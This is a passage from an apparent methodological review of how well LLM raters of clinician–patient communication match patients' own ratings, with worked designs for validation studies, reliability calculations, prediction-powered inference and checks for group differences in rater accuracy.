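| Rater | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
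|---|---|---|---|
| The counsellor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ratings | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ratings and explanations | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The better prompted models came closer to the clients' ranking of the sessions than the counsellors' own ratings did. This is good evidence that a general-purpose LLM can infer something of the client's view from text alone. It's weaker evidence that LLMs are better than people at guessing that view, because the counsellors rated the relationship as they themselves saw it, while the models were told to answer for the client.

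The models' scores were much less useful as estimates of the actual ratings. GPT-4o's mean squared error for goals was 2.03, about twice the error from predicting the clients' average rating for every session (about 1.04). The best of the trained models had an error of 1.00, barely better than predicting the average. It did better on the bond, with an error of 0.70 compared with about 0.86 for the average.

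The trained model's correlations are probably also too high. During training, Li, Wang and colleagues kept the version with the highest correlation on the held-out clients, then reported its results on those same clients. This doesn't affect the prompted models, which weren't trained on the data.

GPT-4o drafted the training explanation for each answer after receiving the client's rating, and one of two counselling experts corrected it. The trained model may therefore have learned how experts explain a low rating, which could differ from the client's own reasons.

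Two of the model's errors show how polite language can mislead it. One client, who had fallen asleep and started the session late, apologised and thanked the counsellor for waiting. The client rated the bond 1.25, but the model predicted 4.25 and cited the exchange as a sign of mutual respect. Another client mentioned feeling a bit better after some time in counselling, then gave only brief replies. That client rated the tasks 1.0, but the model predicted 4.0. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate large errors, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

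In an earlier experiment comparing LLMs with experts on the same collection of sessions, GPT-4's scores correlated at about 0.50 with the experts' alliance ratings when the prompt included detailed scoring guidelines and asked for evidence, according to the review *Artificial Authority*. The guidelines raised the average correlation by 24%. The prompt in the client study had no such guidelines. Adding them might not help in the same way, since they describe what observers should look for. Newer LLMs might also do better than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but that too needs testing against clients' ratings.

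### Ordinary medical visits

In *Leveraging LLM to identify missed information in patient-physician communication*, Zhou, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 98 recorded primary care visits by patients with colds at two American clinics. After the visit, patients rated their satisfaction, how much care the doctor had shown and how clearly the doctor had explained things, each from 1 to 5. The researchers asked Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini whether the doctor had obtained information about the patient's daily habits, medical history and physical examination, and compared its answers with one annotator's. They did not ask it to predict the satisfaction ratings, so the study does not test how well an LLM's scores match them.

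In a separate analysis of the patients' ratings, each extra point for showing care was associated with 3.6 times the odds of higher satisfaction, and each extra point for explaining with 5.1 times the odds. Each patient gave all three ratings on the same form, so these associations may partly reflect one general impression. The number of diagnostic steps the doctor completed had no detectable association with satisfaction, but the estimate was very imprecise (odds ratio 1.47, confidence interval 0.40 to 5.35). Even a perfect check of those steps would therefore not have been a proven measure of patient satisfaction.

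The model was not good at checking the steps either, despite its average accuracy of 90%. For medical history, it found every case where the doctor had obtained it, and both its overall accuracy and the share of its "yes" answers that were correct were 95.95%. This is only possible if it answered "yes" for every visit, including those where the doctor had missed the history. The figures for the physical examination likewise imply that it caught none of the omissions. For daily habits, its accuracy was 77%, lower than the 81% it would have scored by answering "yes" every time.

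No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a prompted LLM's scores with patients' ratings of the same visits on CAHPS, the CARE Measure, or the "heard and understood" questions used in palliative care. The ISRCTN-registered trial *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* does use the CAHPS communication score, but to test whether an AI scribe changes patients' ratings of their doctors.

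Two other studies use similar language but don't test their methods against patients' judgement. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost*, trained a model to predict alliance ratings for dialogues taken from books and blogs. Almost all of those ratings came from Google's Gemini, so the model's accuracy mainly shows how well it reproduces Gemini's ratings. *COMPASS* (2024) estimates the alliance by comparing each turn of a therapy session with the items of an alliance questionnaire. Its evidence for the method is that it helps to classify sessions.

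Suitable medical data already exist. *Somtimes*, a paper on grouping similar conversations, describes verbatim transcripts of palliative care consultations with 231 hospital patients who had advanced cancer. The patients completed surveys before and after the consultation, including questions about their satisfaction with it. *Examining the relationships among physician implicit bias, language, and Hispanic patient satisfaction* used professional transcripts of clinic visits and software that counts words by category. Where patients' consent allows it, researchers could run an LLM rater on collections like these without recording new visits.

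### Why the correlations are weak

The patient with the lung nodule rated the doctor's understanding 2, and the LLM rated it 5. The survey may be noisy, and she may have ticked "fair" carelessly when she would have ticked "good" an hour later. Her disappointment may not have shown in the transcript. Or the transcript may have contained enough evidence, since the doctor failed to return to her sister's cancer, and the model rated poorly because it missed this. A weak correlation across many consultations could come from any mixture of these causes.

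To measure the noise, researchers can ask some patients the same questions twice and correct the correlation for any inconsistency in their answers. Lalk and colleagues cite correlations of 0.54 to 0.70 between repeated ratings on the questionnaire used in the German therapy study. If reliability were only 0.54, a perfect rater could still reach a correlation of about 0.73 (the square root of 0.54), so noise can't be the main reason for a correlation of 0.16. The result from the model given only the patient's identity also supports this conclusion, because mostly random ratings would not have been so predictable from the same patient's other sessions.

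That result also suggests that transcripts lack some information. Some patients may rate everybody more generously than other patients do. This tendency isn't noise, because a generous patient would give similar answers if asked twice, but a rater that has only one conversation is unlikely to detect it. Researchers could test for missing information by having people predict the patient's answers from the transcript alone, and then again with the audio, the video or the patient's earlier ratings. If the predictions improve, the added material contained information that the transcript lacked.

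Watching a video of an appointment may not give raters enough information to match patients' own ratings. The English family doctors who watched recorded appointments reached a correlation of only 0.35 with the patients, and the psychiatric interviewers did about as well after taking part in the conversation. Text counselling avoids much of the problem of missing information because the model reads the same words as the client, with no lost tone of voice or transcription errors. GPT-4o's correlations were higher there than those of the automatic systems for spoken conversations. That would fit the idea that missing information matters, but the systems were too different for a fair comparison.

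The text counselling study compared different models on the same conversations and patients' ratings, which can show whether a poor rater is to blame for a weak match. On goals, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.43 for GPT-4o, so the weaker model had failed to use evidence that was in the text. Training raised Llama's correlation from 0.24 to 0.52, though the true gain is probably smaller because of how the researchers selected the final version. If careful human readers and several LLMs all reached the same limit on a set of transcripts, a better model would be unlikely to help much.

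Averaging each clinician's scores over many patients would probably raise the correlation without showing the cause, because it reduces chance differences from all three sources at once.

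## Designing a validation study against patients

An institution that wants to use an LLM rater has to test it on its own visits, because so few published results come from patients in ordinary medical visits. Suppose a group of clinics employs a coach who helps clinicians communicate better. The coach has time to review one visit in ten, and the clinics hope to use an LLM rater to find the visits that patients would rate worst.

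### Stating the claim

The clinics should first write down what they want to show. They might claim that, among clinicians whose visits were not used to build the rater, the tenth of visits it scores lowest contains far more of the patients' lowest-rated visits than would be expected by chance. This claim specifies the standard (the patients' ratings), the unit (the visit) and the scope (clinicians new to the rater).

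Other uses need other claims. A manager may want to compare clinicians, and a clinician may want to know which of her own visits went badly. A rater can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another, as this invented example of nine visits shows:

| Clinician | LLM rater's scores | Patients' ratings of the same visits | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 and 2 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 and 3 |
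| C | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 and 4 |

The between-clinician correlation, which compares the clinicians' averages, is 1, so the manager would get a perfect ranking. The within-clinician correlation, which compares visits to the same clinician after subtracting that clinician's average from each score and rating, is −1, so each clinician's list of bad visits would contain the ones patients rated highest. The visit-level correlation, which pools all nine visits regardless of clinician, is 0. A pattern like this could occur if clinicians made more sympathetic remarks when a visit was going badly, while the clinicians who were warmest in general had the happiest patients.

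The coach chooses from all the clinicians' visits, so the clinics' claim is about individual visits. The clinics should also report the within-clinician correlation. If it is near zero, the rater may only be identifying unpopular clinicians, and the coach would see the same few people every week.

Averages usually agree better than single ratings, as they did for the surgeons in the breast cancer study. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared LLM raters with people on 300 samples of chatbot behaviour. On guardedness, the correlation was 0.60 for single samples and 0.78 for each chatbot's average. But the LLM raters judged deference poorly even when ratings were averaged, so averaging doesn't always make up for a weak rater.

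In their study of English family doctors, Burt and colleagues illustrated the same effect by simulating 100 doctors. A single patient's rating correlated only weakly with the doctor's skill, but the average of 30 patients' ratings correlated with it at 0.97. The simulation assumed that each doctor communicated equally well in every consultation and that better doctors got better ratings on average. It therefore shows how much averaging can help if patients and observers value the same things, but a real study has to test whether they do.

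### Collecting recordings and ratings

The clinics should invite every eligible patient over a set period, record the visits of those who agree, and ask each patient about the visit on the same day. According to *The association between survey timing and patient-reported experiences with hospitals*, most studies of timing have found that patients give poorer evaluations the later they are asked. Patients asked later may also be rating how their treatment turned out. Because patients may be more polite while still at the clinic, the clinics could send the questions by phone that evening and promise that the clinician won't see individual answers.

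Researchers should record how many patients refused to be recorded or didn't answer the questions, and how those patients differed from the rest in age, language and reason for the visit.

Low ratings may be too rare to study in an ordinary sample. Burt and colleagues recorded more than 500 consultations and selected 56 to analyse: the 28 with the lowest patient scores, and 28 chosen at random from those in which the patient had rated everything "good" or "very good". This is an efficient way to look for a link between the rater's scores and patients' scores, but it exaggerates how common bad visits are. Clinics that do the same should weight the results to the true proportions before estimating how the rater would perform in daily use.

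The number of visits needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If the correlation is 0.40, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55 with 100 visits and from 0.31 to 0.48 with 400. The clinics might therefore test the rater on 400 visits, with ten patients for each of 40 clinicians. Visits to the same clinician tend to resemble each other, so the true intervals will be somewhat wider. Burt and colleagues allowed for this by drawing 1,000 new samples of doctors from their data, keeping each doctor's visits together, and measuring how much the correlation varied.

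Ten surveys per clinician are too few for comparing clinicians, because most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between patients of the same clinician. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k surveys, where p is the share of the variation in single ratings that clinicians account for:

reliability = k × p ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × p)

If p is 5%, an average of 76 surveys has a reliability of 76 × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 75 × 0.05) = 3.8 ÷ 4.75 = 0.8. An average of ten has a reliability of only 0.34. The requirement changes quickly with p:

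| Share of variation due to clinicians | Surveys per clinician for 0.7 | Surveys per clinician for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 76 | 130 |
| 5% | 45 | 76 |
| 8% | 27 | 46 |
| 10% | 21 | 36 |

Real shares cover roughly this range. In *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care*, Roberts, Campbell and colleagues (2014) analysed 7,721 patients' ratings of 105 English family doctors. Differences between doctors in the same practice accounted for 6.4% of the variation in communication scores, and differences between practices for another 1.8%. The team calculated that a doctor's average needs 27 ratings for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for some purposes, and 46 for 0.8, which is desirable when more is at stake. By the same formula, comparing doctors within one practice takes about 58 ratings for 0.8, because differences between practices no longer add to the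 variation between the doctors being compared.

*How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability*, a study of the Japanese CARE Measure, puts the number at 38. *The discriminative power of patient experience surveys* cites a share of 3% for doctors' communication in a survey about hip and knee surgery. *Does an “EZ” Survey Improve the Data Quality* compared CAHPS with a simplified version and found that the reliability of providers' average communication scores was zero for CAHPS and 0.47 for the simplified version. The clinics should therefore estimate p from their own surveys.

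At 5%, comparing 40 clinicians fairly would take 3,040 surveys. If a quarter of patients answered, the clinics would have to approach more than 12,000. An LLM rater can score every recorded visit and so produce very stable averages for each clinician, but those averages may still be consistently wrong, and only the surveys can show that.

### Holding out patients and clinicians

The developer will need some visits for writing the prompt, choosing the model and correcting its ratings if they are too high or too low on average. None of the patients or clinicians in those visits should appear in the test. The psychotherapy studies showed that a model can score much better when it recognises patients, and a prompt that suits one clinician's way of talking may suit few others.

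In their psychiatric study, Shi and colleagues kept patients separate in this way but not interviewers, so the results may overstate how well the models would perform with new interviewers. The clinics could use ten clinicians and their patients for development and the other 40 for the test.

Before anyone looks at the test ratings, the clinics should settle everything that affects a score, including the exact model version, its settings, the full prompt, the transcription software, the number of runs per visit and how blank items are handled. A name such as "GPT-5" doesn't identify the version if the provider updates the model without changing the name. Small changes in the prompt's wording can also matter. The review of LLM judges in healthcare by Li and colleagues describes a model that marked medical students leniently until the prompt told it to be stricter.

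### How much agreement is possible

Random error in either set of ratings lowers the correlation between them. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of survey)

Suppose that the correlation would be 0.60 if both measurements were free of random error. The reliability of the LLM rater's scores is 0.90 and that of the survey is 0.60. The clinics should expect to observe

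0.60 × √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.60 × 0.735 = 0.44

Even if the true correlation were 1, they would observe only about 0.73. A result of 0.44 would therefore be better than it looks.

The formula can also correct an observed correlation for unreliable measurement. In the English study, observers' and patients' scores correlated at 0.29, or 0.33 after correcting for inconsistency among the observers. If the patients' forms had a reliability of 0.60, correcting for unreliability in both sets of scores would give 0.29 ÷ √(0.77 × 0.60) = 0.43.

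The result depends heavily on which reliability estimate is used. Cronbach's alpha would be the wrong choice, because a patient in a bad mood could lower all her answers at once and alpha would stay high. Asking some patients the same questions again a day or two later gives a more relevant estimate, although it counts real changes of mind as error. For the LLM rater, repeated runs on one transcript overestimate reliability, because every run shares any errors in the transcript.

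The correction also can't show that the ratings measure the right thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared LLM raters' scores for 1,600 summaries of news articles with the ratings of three experts and five crowdworkers. For the largest model, the average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The reliability of the crowdworkers' average rating was about 0.83, so they weren't answering at random, and correcting for their inconsistency would barely change the 0.04. A model 64 times the size of the smallest agreed much better with the experts but hardly any better with the crowdworkers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's did.

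The crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article and hardly at all with which program had written the summary, so they would not have helped a developer compare programs, however reliable they were. A clinic can similarly check whether patients' ratings differ between the clinicians it wants to compare.

The clinics should report the observed correlation first, with the corrected one beside it. The coach will work from scores that still contain errors, and correcting the correlation doesn't improve the list of visits.

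### What a correlation means for the coach

A correlation of 0.40 sounds respectable, but it doesn't tell the coach how many of the flagged visits were bad ones. We can estimate that by assuming that scores and ratings follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each is bell-shaped and they are related in a straight line. Of 100 visits that the score places in its bottom tenth, the number that are also in the patients' bottom tenth would be:

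| Correlation | Visits in the patients' bottom tenth, per 100 flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 10 |
| 0.29 | 21 |
| 0.40 | 27 |
| 0.70 | 47 |

The values of 0.29 and 0.40 are close to what the psychiatric study found for software alone and for software combined with the interviewer's guess. At 0.40, the coach would find bad visits almost three times as often as by picking at random, which could be a sensible use of the coach's time. But 73 of the 100 flagged visits would not be among those that patients rated worst, and about 23 would be in the better half of all visits. Since there are as many flagged visits as worst-rated ones, the score would also miss 73% of the worst-rated visits. The clinics could not fairly treat a flag as evidence that a clinician had upset a patient.

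So many patients give the top score that real ratings aren't bell-shaped, so the clinics should count the overlap directly in their test data. With 400 visits, the rater would flag 40. If 11 of those were in the patients' bottom tenth, the overlap would be 27.5%, with a confidence interval from about 16% to 43%. That is clearly better than the 10% expected by chance, but still a rough estimate. Before counting, the clinics need a rule for any ties at the boundary of the bottom tenth.

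### Setting a pass mark in advance

Published pass marks mostly suit a panel of human raters who have all judged the same kind of material. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, then compares the LLM's kappa with the agreement among the humans. Of the 54 models it tested, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), an LLM can replace human annotators if it does significantly better than at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a panel of humans and an LLM agrees about as well as an all-human panel, and often needs only about 100 items.

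These rules could help a medical school decide whether an LLM can replace one of its trained observers. They don't transfer easily to patients, because each visit has only one patient, so there is no panel to compare the LLM with. A threshold of 0.80 would also be unattainable if the survey's reliability were 0.60, since even a perfect rater could then expect only 0.77. *AltRA-Test* also warns that when human agreement is very low, a passing result doesn't show that the labels contain a useful signal, and that the test can't detect errors the LLM shares with the humans.

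A pass mark for the clinics should come from the decision they face. They might require all of the following:

- At least 20% of flagged visits are in the patients' bottom tenth, and the whole confidence interval is above 10%.
- The correlation with patients' ratings is higher than for any simple baseline, with a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero.
- The within-clinician correlation is clearly above zero.

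The 20% is a judgement about the coach's time. If each review took a whole morning, the clinics might ask for more.

Developers should write the rule down before the test because a disappointing rater nearly always does well on some measure. In the psychiatric study, ridge regression had the highest correlation of the automatic models but also the largest average error. Support vector regression had the smallest average error (15.1 points) but a correlation of only 0.240. A developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could have called either model the best.

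### Comparing with simple baselines

An LLM rater should do better than very simple methods. The simplest is to give every visit the average rating from the development visits. This method can't rank visits, but the LLM rater should have a smaller error than it does. In studies of therapy and counselling, automated systems have often barely beaten this baseline.

Visit length is another simple predictor. Longer visits may please patients, and longer transcripts give a clinician more chances to say something the rater scores highly. The clinics can correlate patients' ratings with the length of the visit in minutes, and then with the number of words the clinician spoke. If either measure predicts the ratings as well as the LLM rater does, they don't need the LLM. They should also check whether the rater still predicts patients' ratings among visits of similar length.

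The most demanding baseline is the clinician's own prediction of the patient's answers, made after each visit and before seeing any score. The clinician should not be asked to rate her own performance instead, because that is a different question. English family doctors' ratings of themselves barely predicted their patients' ratings, while the psychiatric interviewers' guesses about the patient did better. The settings were too different to prove that the question made the difference, but the interviewers' question matches the claim being tested, which is about the patient's experience.

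A clinician's guesses may also reflect their rating habits. In *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, differences between therapists accounted for 44% of the variation in therapists' ratings of the alliance, but only 0.8% of the variation in clients' ratings. Some therapists rated nearly all their relationships highly, but their clients' ratings were not correspondingly higher. Comparing guesses within each clinician removes the effect of this habit and tests the clinician's judgement more fairly.

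If patients have rated earlier visits, those ratings are another baseline, and probably a strong one. The clinics should also test whether adding the LLM's score to the best baseline improves the prediction, since an LLM that does slightly worse than clinicians could still be useful if it flags visits they miss. Small gains are hard to confirm. Even with 400 visits, correlations of 0.40 and 0.30 might not differ significantly.

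### Retesting after updates

A passing result applies to the version the clinics tested. When the provider releases a new model, or anyone changes the prompt or the transcription software, the clinics should run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare both with the patients' ratings.

The comparison should cover average scores as well as correlations. If the new version scores visits 0.3 points higher on average, clinicians will seem to improve on the day of the update, and a fixed cut-off will flag fewer visits. Running both versions on the same 400 visits will easily show such a shift. It will also show whether the two versions flag the same visits, since they may flag different ones even if their correlations are equal.

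The clinics should collect new recordings and ratings regularly, because the old ones can't be used indefinitely. If developers try several updates and keep the one that does best on the old recordings, those recordings have become development data. The mix of patients may also change, and so may the way clinicians talk, especially once they know that software is scoring them. Li and colleagues recommend tracking versions, watching for drift in the scores and revalidating periodically. They also suggest a "silent mode", in which the system scores real visits but nobody sees or acts on the results until the evaluation is complete.

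### Correcting averages with a smaller survey

Even a rater with a modest correlation may help the clinics estimate how satisfied their patients are on average. The method, called prediction-powered inference, comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It uses a small survey to measure how far the automated scores are off, then removes that error from the average of a much larger number of scores:

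corrected average = average score without surveys + average of (patient's rating − score) with surveys

Suppose the clinics have 5,000 visits with an LLM score but no survey, and the scores average 4.3 out of 5. They also have 200 visits with both a score and a survey. In those, the LLM's scores average 4.4 and the patients' ratings average 4.0, so the LLM's scores are 0.4 points too high on average. The corrected average is 4.3 − 0.4 = 3.9, whereas the surveys alone would have given 4.0. The corrected average is lower because the LLM scored the 200 surveyed visits slightly higher than the others, which suggests that those visits were slightly better than usual.

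That adjustment takes the rater's scores at full strength, which is too much for a weak rater. If the scores and ratings are equally spread out and there are many visits without surveys, the variance of the corrected average is 2 × (1 − r) times that of the surveys alone. At a correlation of 0.40 that is 1.2, so the clinics would have done better to ignore the LLM. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, describe a refinement that gives the scores a weight between 0 and 1:

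corrected average = survey average + weight × (average score without surveys − average score with surveys)

With equal spreads, the best weight here is about 0.38, slightly less than the correlation. The estimate becomes 4.0 + 0.38 × (4.3 − 4.4) = 3.96.

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of surveys a study needs only slightly unless the model's ratings correlate strongly with patients' own. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when visits without surveys are plentiful, the number of surveys needed for a given precision falls by a proportion roughly equal to the square of that correlation. A study that needed 200 surveys would need 168 with a correlation of 0.40, and 183 with a correlation of 0.29. Halving the number would take a correlation of about 0.71. At the correlations found so far, a study would still need most of its patient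 surveys.

With very few surveys, the correction can make the estimate worse, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves, because the clinics must estimate the weight from the same small sample. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues show that the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of surveys. A correlation of 0.29 therefore requires at least 14 surveys, and one of 0.15 requires at least 47. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) doesn't report corrected results from fewer than 15 human-labelled cases. These minimums rule out separate corrections for clinicians who have only a few surveys each.

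The method fails more seriously when the patients who answer differ from those who don't. If unhappy patients tend to ignore the survey, the results will understate the rater's generosity, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues found that every version of the method, as well as using the surveys alone, gave biased results when the chance of getting an answer depended on what that answer would have been. Weighting can help if the difference comes from something the clinics have recorded, such as age, but not if it comes from the dissatisfaction itself. The clinics would therefore learn more by choosing 200 visits at random and phoning until nearly all those patients had answered than by sending 1,000 forms and getting 200 back.

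The method also fails if the developer has used the same surveys to train the model or tune the prompt. The rater's errors on those visits will be unusually small, so the confidence interval will be too narrow. Surveys collected before a model update also can't correct scores produced after it.

Finally, the correction applies to an average. Subtracting 0.4 from every visit's score would not change the order of the visits or the coach's list. Applying one correction to every clinician would also assume that the rater scores them all too high by the same amount, which needs a separate test.

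### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| This patient felt unheard | The patient's own answer; a score can only prompt someone to ask |
| Low scores find visits worth reviewing | Overlap with the patients' lowest-rated visits, for new patients and clinicians, compared with chance and with clinicians' guesses |
| A clinician can use the scores to see which of her own visits went worse | A within-clinician correlation clearly above zero, from several surveys for each of many clinicians |
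| One clinician's patients have better experiences than another's | A between-clinician correlation across many clinicians, enough surveys for reliable averages (about 76 each if clinicians account for 5% of the variation), and similar errors for each clinician |
| Patients' average rating across the clinics is 3.96 | Surveys of a random sample with few refusals, combined with the scores by prediction-powered inference |
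| Patients' experience improved this year | Random surveys in both years, and scores from one fixed version of the rater |
| An updated rater is as good as the old one | Both versions' scores for the same recordings, compared with patients' ratings that nobody used to choose the update |

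## Checking whether errors fall on some groups more than others

A rater that passes the clinics' test overall may still fail for some of their patients. Differential validity means that a score is more accurate for some groups of patients or clinicians than for others. In this invented example, 1,000 patients rated their visits, and 100 of them spoke English as a second language:

| | First-language speakers | Second-language speakers | All |
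|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Visits that patients rated poor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Poor visits the rater flagged | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Good visits the rater flagged by mistake | 45 | 1 | 46 |
| Agreement with patients | 93% | 91% | 93% |

The rater flagged 80% of the poor visits among first-language speakers but only 20% among second-language speakers. Agreement still looks sound in both groups because most visits are good and the rater leaves most of those unflagged. The difference in flagging could arise if second-language speakers tended to go quiet when they were unhappy, while first-language speakers complained.

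Something similar happens in automated essay marking. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 on 12,100 English essays by speakers of 11 other languages. Human examiners had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. For every first language, the model chose the same band as the examiners for 76% to 80% of essays. But agreement varied more between languages within the low and high bands. The model agreed with the examiners on 66% of the low-band essays by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers, compared with 48% of those by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. In the high band, it agreed on 86% of German speakers' essays and 52% of Japanese speakers'.

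The cause was that the European-language writers scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher within every band, on a scale from 0 to 5. Gayed could not tell whether their essays were slightly better, because the public data include only the band. Essays are very different from consultations, but a similar offset could affect the ratings of clinicians who work in a second language.

### Patient race and the stage of the visit

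In *SocialLM*, Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for differences by race in recordings of 91 real American primary care visits from nearly two decades ago. They transcribed the recordings with software and cut them into 508 three-minute segments. Trained coders had rated 20 behaviours in each segment, including the doctor's warmth, empathy and hurry and the patient's distress. The researchers reduced the ratings to present or absent for negative emotions and to high or low for the other behaviours.

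They then tested nine combinations of model and prompt, using two small models (Flan-T5 and Gemma 2) and one large one (Llama 3.1). The best combination had an average balanced accuracy of 0.588, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.947 for the doctor's irritation, but the coders had found irritation in only about two segments. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Seventy-four of the visits involved White patients and 17 involved non-White patients. Averaged over the nine set-ups, balanced accuracy differed most clearly on these behaviours:

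| Behaviour | White patients | Non-White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's hurry | 0.450 | 0.215 |
| Doctor's irritation | 0.637 | 0.507 |
| Patient's empathy | 0.494 | 0.604 |
| Doctor's empathy | 0.584 | 0.494 |
| Patient's distress | 0.584 | 0.515 |

The two largest gaps are misleading because the coders found no hurried or irritated doctors in the visits with non-White patients. The figures of 0.215 and 0.507 therefore can't show whether the models would have detected any. The average over the other 18 behaviours is 0.529 for White patients and 0.525 for non-White patients, so the study is weak evidence of a general racial gap. The lower accuracy for the doctor's empathy deserves a larger test, since it depends on about eight segments in which coders rated that empathy high.

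The researchers also compared how often each set-up gave the two groups a high rating, and counted a ratio below four-fifths as a disparity. Llama had disparities on six behaviours and the smaller models had none. A rater that matched the coders perfectly would fail this test on warmth, because the coders rated the doctor's warmth as high in 53% of segments with White patients and 34% with non-White patients, a ratio of 0.64. A rater that called every doctor warm would pass. No model had a disparity on warmth, which suggests that they all missed the difference the coders recorded.

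Accuracy was also higher in the middle of the visit (0.532 on average) than in the first three minutes (0.499) or the last three (0.507), perhaps because the middle contains more back-and-forth conversation. The hardest segments often involved anxious patients whom the doctor was reassuring, patients who felt that earlier doctors had not listened, or physical examinations with little talk. Difficult segments also contained fewer polite and positive words. Scores might therefore be less accurate for groups of patients who express themselves less effusively, though the study did not test this.

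Bedmutha and colleagues combined the models after dividing the segments into six groups by the patient's race and the stage of the visit. They gave each model more weight in the groups where it had agreed better with the coders. The combination's average balanced accuracy was 0.664, compared with 0.614 for the best single set-up on each behaviour and 0.606 for a combination without the group weights. Some of the gain is probably luck, because they reported the best of many weighted versions for each behaviour. They did not report the combination's accuracy by race, so it is unclear whether it narrowed any gap between racial groups. The combination also uses the patient's race as an input, so identical conversations could get different scores if the patients' races differed.

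### Two LLM raters and the same speeches

A difference in scores between groups can come from the communication or from the rater. Having two models rate the same texts helps to separate these causes. In *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 each wrote a doctor's speech announcing a diagnosis to each of 156 imaginary patients, who varied in age, sex, education, region of origin and illness. Both models then rated all 312 speeches from 1 to 3 on affective empathy (sharing the patient's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding the patient's situation).

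Scores for cognitive empathy were high for nearly everyone. For affective empathy, GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.51 and Claude's averaged 2.21, and the two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.46 for speeches Claude had written and 0.28 for speeches GPT-4o had written. Both raters scored Claude's speeches to patients with a medical degree about half a point lower than its speeches to patients with a high-school education or less, so the speeches themselves probably differed. But GPT-4o scored Claude's speeches to children and older people 0.26 points higher than those to other adults, while Claude's scores differed by only 0.03. A developer who relied on GPT-4o alone might have concluded that Claude was colder to middle-aged patients.

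Neither rater's scores differed significantly by the patient's sex or region. Both raters scored GPT-4o's speeches higher, by 0.33 and 0.26 points. Yao and colleagues report that GPT-4o inflated the scores of its own speeches while Claude marked its own down, but GPT-4o may have written more empathic speeches.

Four members of the research team rated 40 of GPT-4o's speeches, ten each for African women, African men, European women and European men. GPT-4o's scores were significantly higher than theirs for every group, but Claude's were not. The human raters found less affective empathy in the speeches to African women than in those to European women (P = 0.029). Neither model's scores differed significantly between these two groups, which the researchers took as a sign that LLMs may miss biases that people notice. The evidence is thin, because both models also tended to score the speeches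 to African women lower (P = 0.138 for GPT-4o and 0.075 for Claude), and ten speeches per group are too few to rule out a real difference. The human raters also saw each patient's sex and origin, so their expectations may have influenced their ratings.

### Language, dialect and autism

Human examiners tend to give second-language speakers lower marks for communication. *Attitude and communication skills of German medical students*, a study of 365 students, found this in a practical exam. *Exploring sociodemographic subgroup differences in multiple mini-interview (MMI) performance* found it in selection interviews in Hamburg, even though the raters were told to ignore grammar and vocabulary mistakes. The Hamburg researchers argue that the gap may be fair, because doctors there must make themselves understood in German. An LLM rater that closely matches such examiners will reproduce the gap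 whether or not it is fair.

A transcript hides a clinician's accent but keeps any unusual grammar. In *A randomised controlled pilot trial of the influence of non-native English accents*, Kozato, Patel and Shikino (2020) filmed an actor playing a medical student in four versions of one mock exam, with near-identical scripts, to isolate the effect of accent on examiners' scores. A developer could run an LLM rater that uses audio on similar videos to check whether accent affects its scores.

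Dialect can cause errors even when the model reads only text. If a model corrects a patient's speech, as the title of *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) suggests it may, its quotations will no longer match the transcript. A developer who already checks quotations with software can see whether mismatches are more common among speakers of one dialect. Interpreted visits also need separate results, because the rater may be reading words that the patient never heard.

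The rubric itself may be wrong for autistic patients. *Barriers and facilitators to primary healthcare encounters as reported by autistic adults* lists direct language, fewer open-ended questions and advance warning of what will happen as ways to improve primary care visits. A doctor who had adapted well could therefore lose points on a rubric that gives credit for open questions. *Communication in Autistic Adults* explains that better rapport is associated with more eye contact and small sounds such as "mm-hm" between non-autistic people, but with less of them between autistic people.

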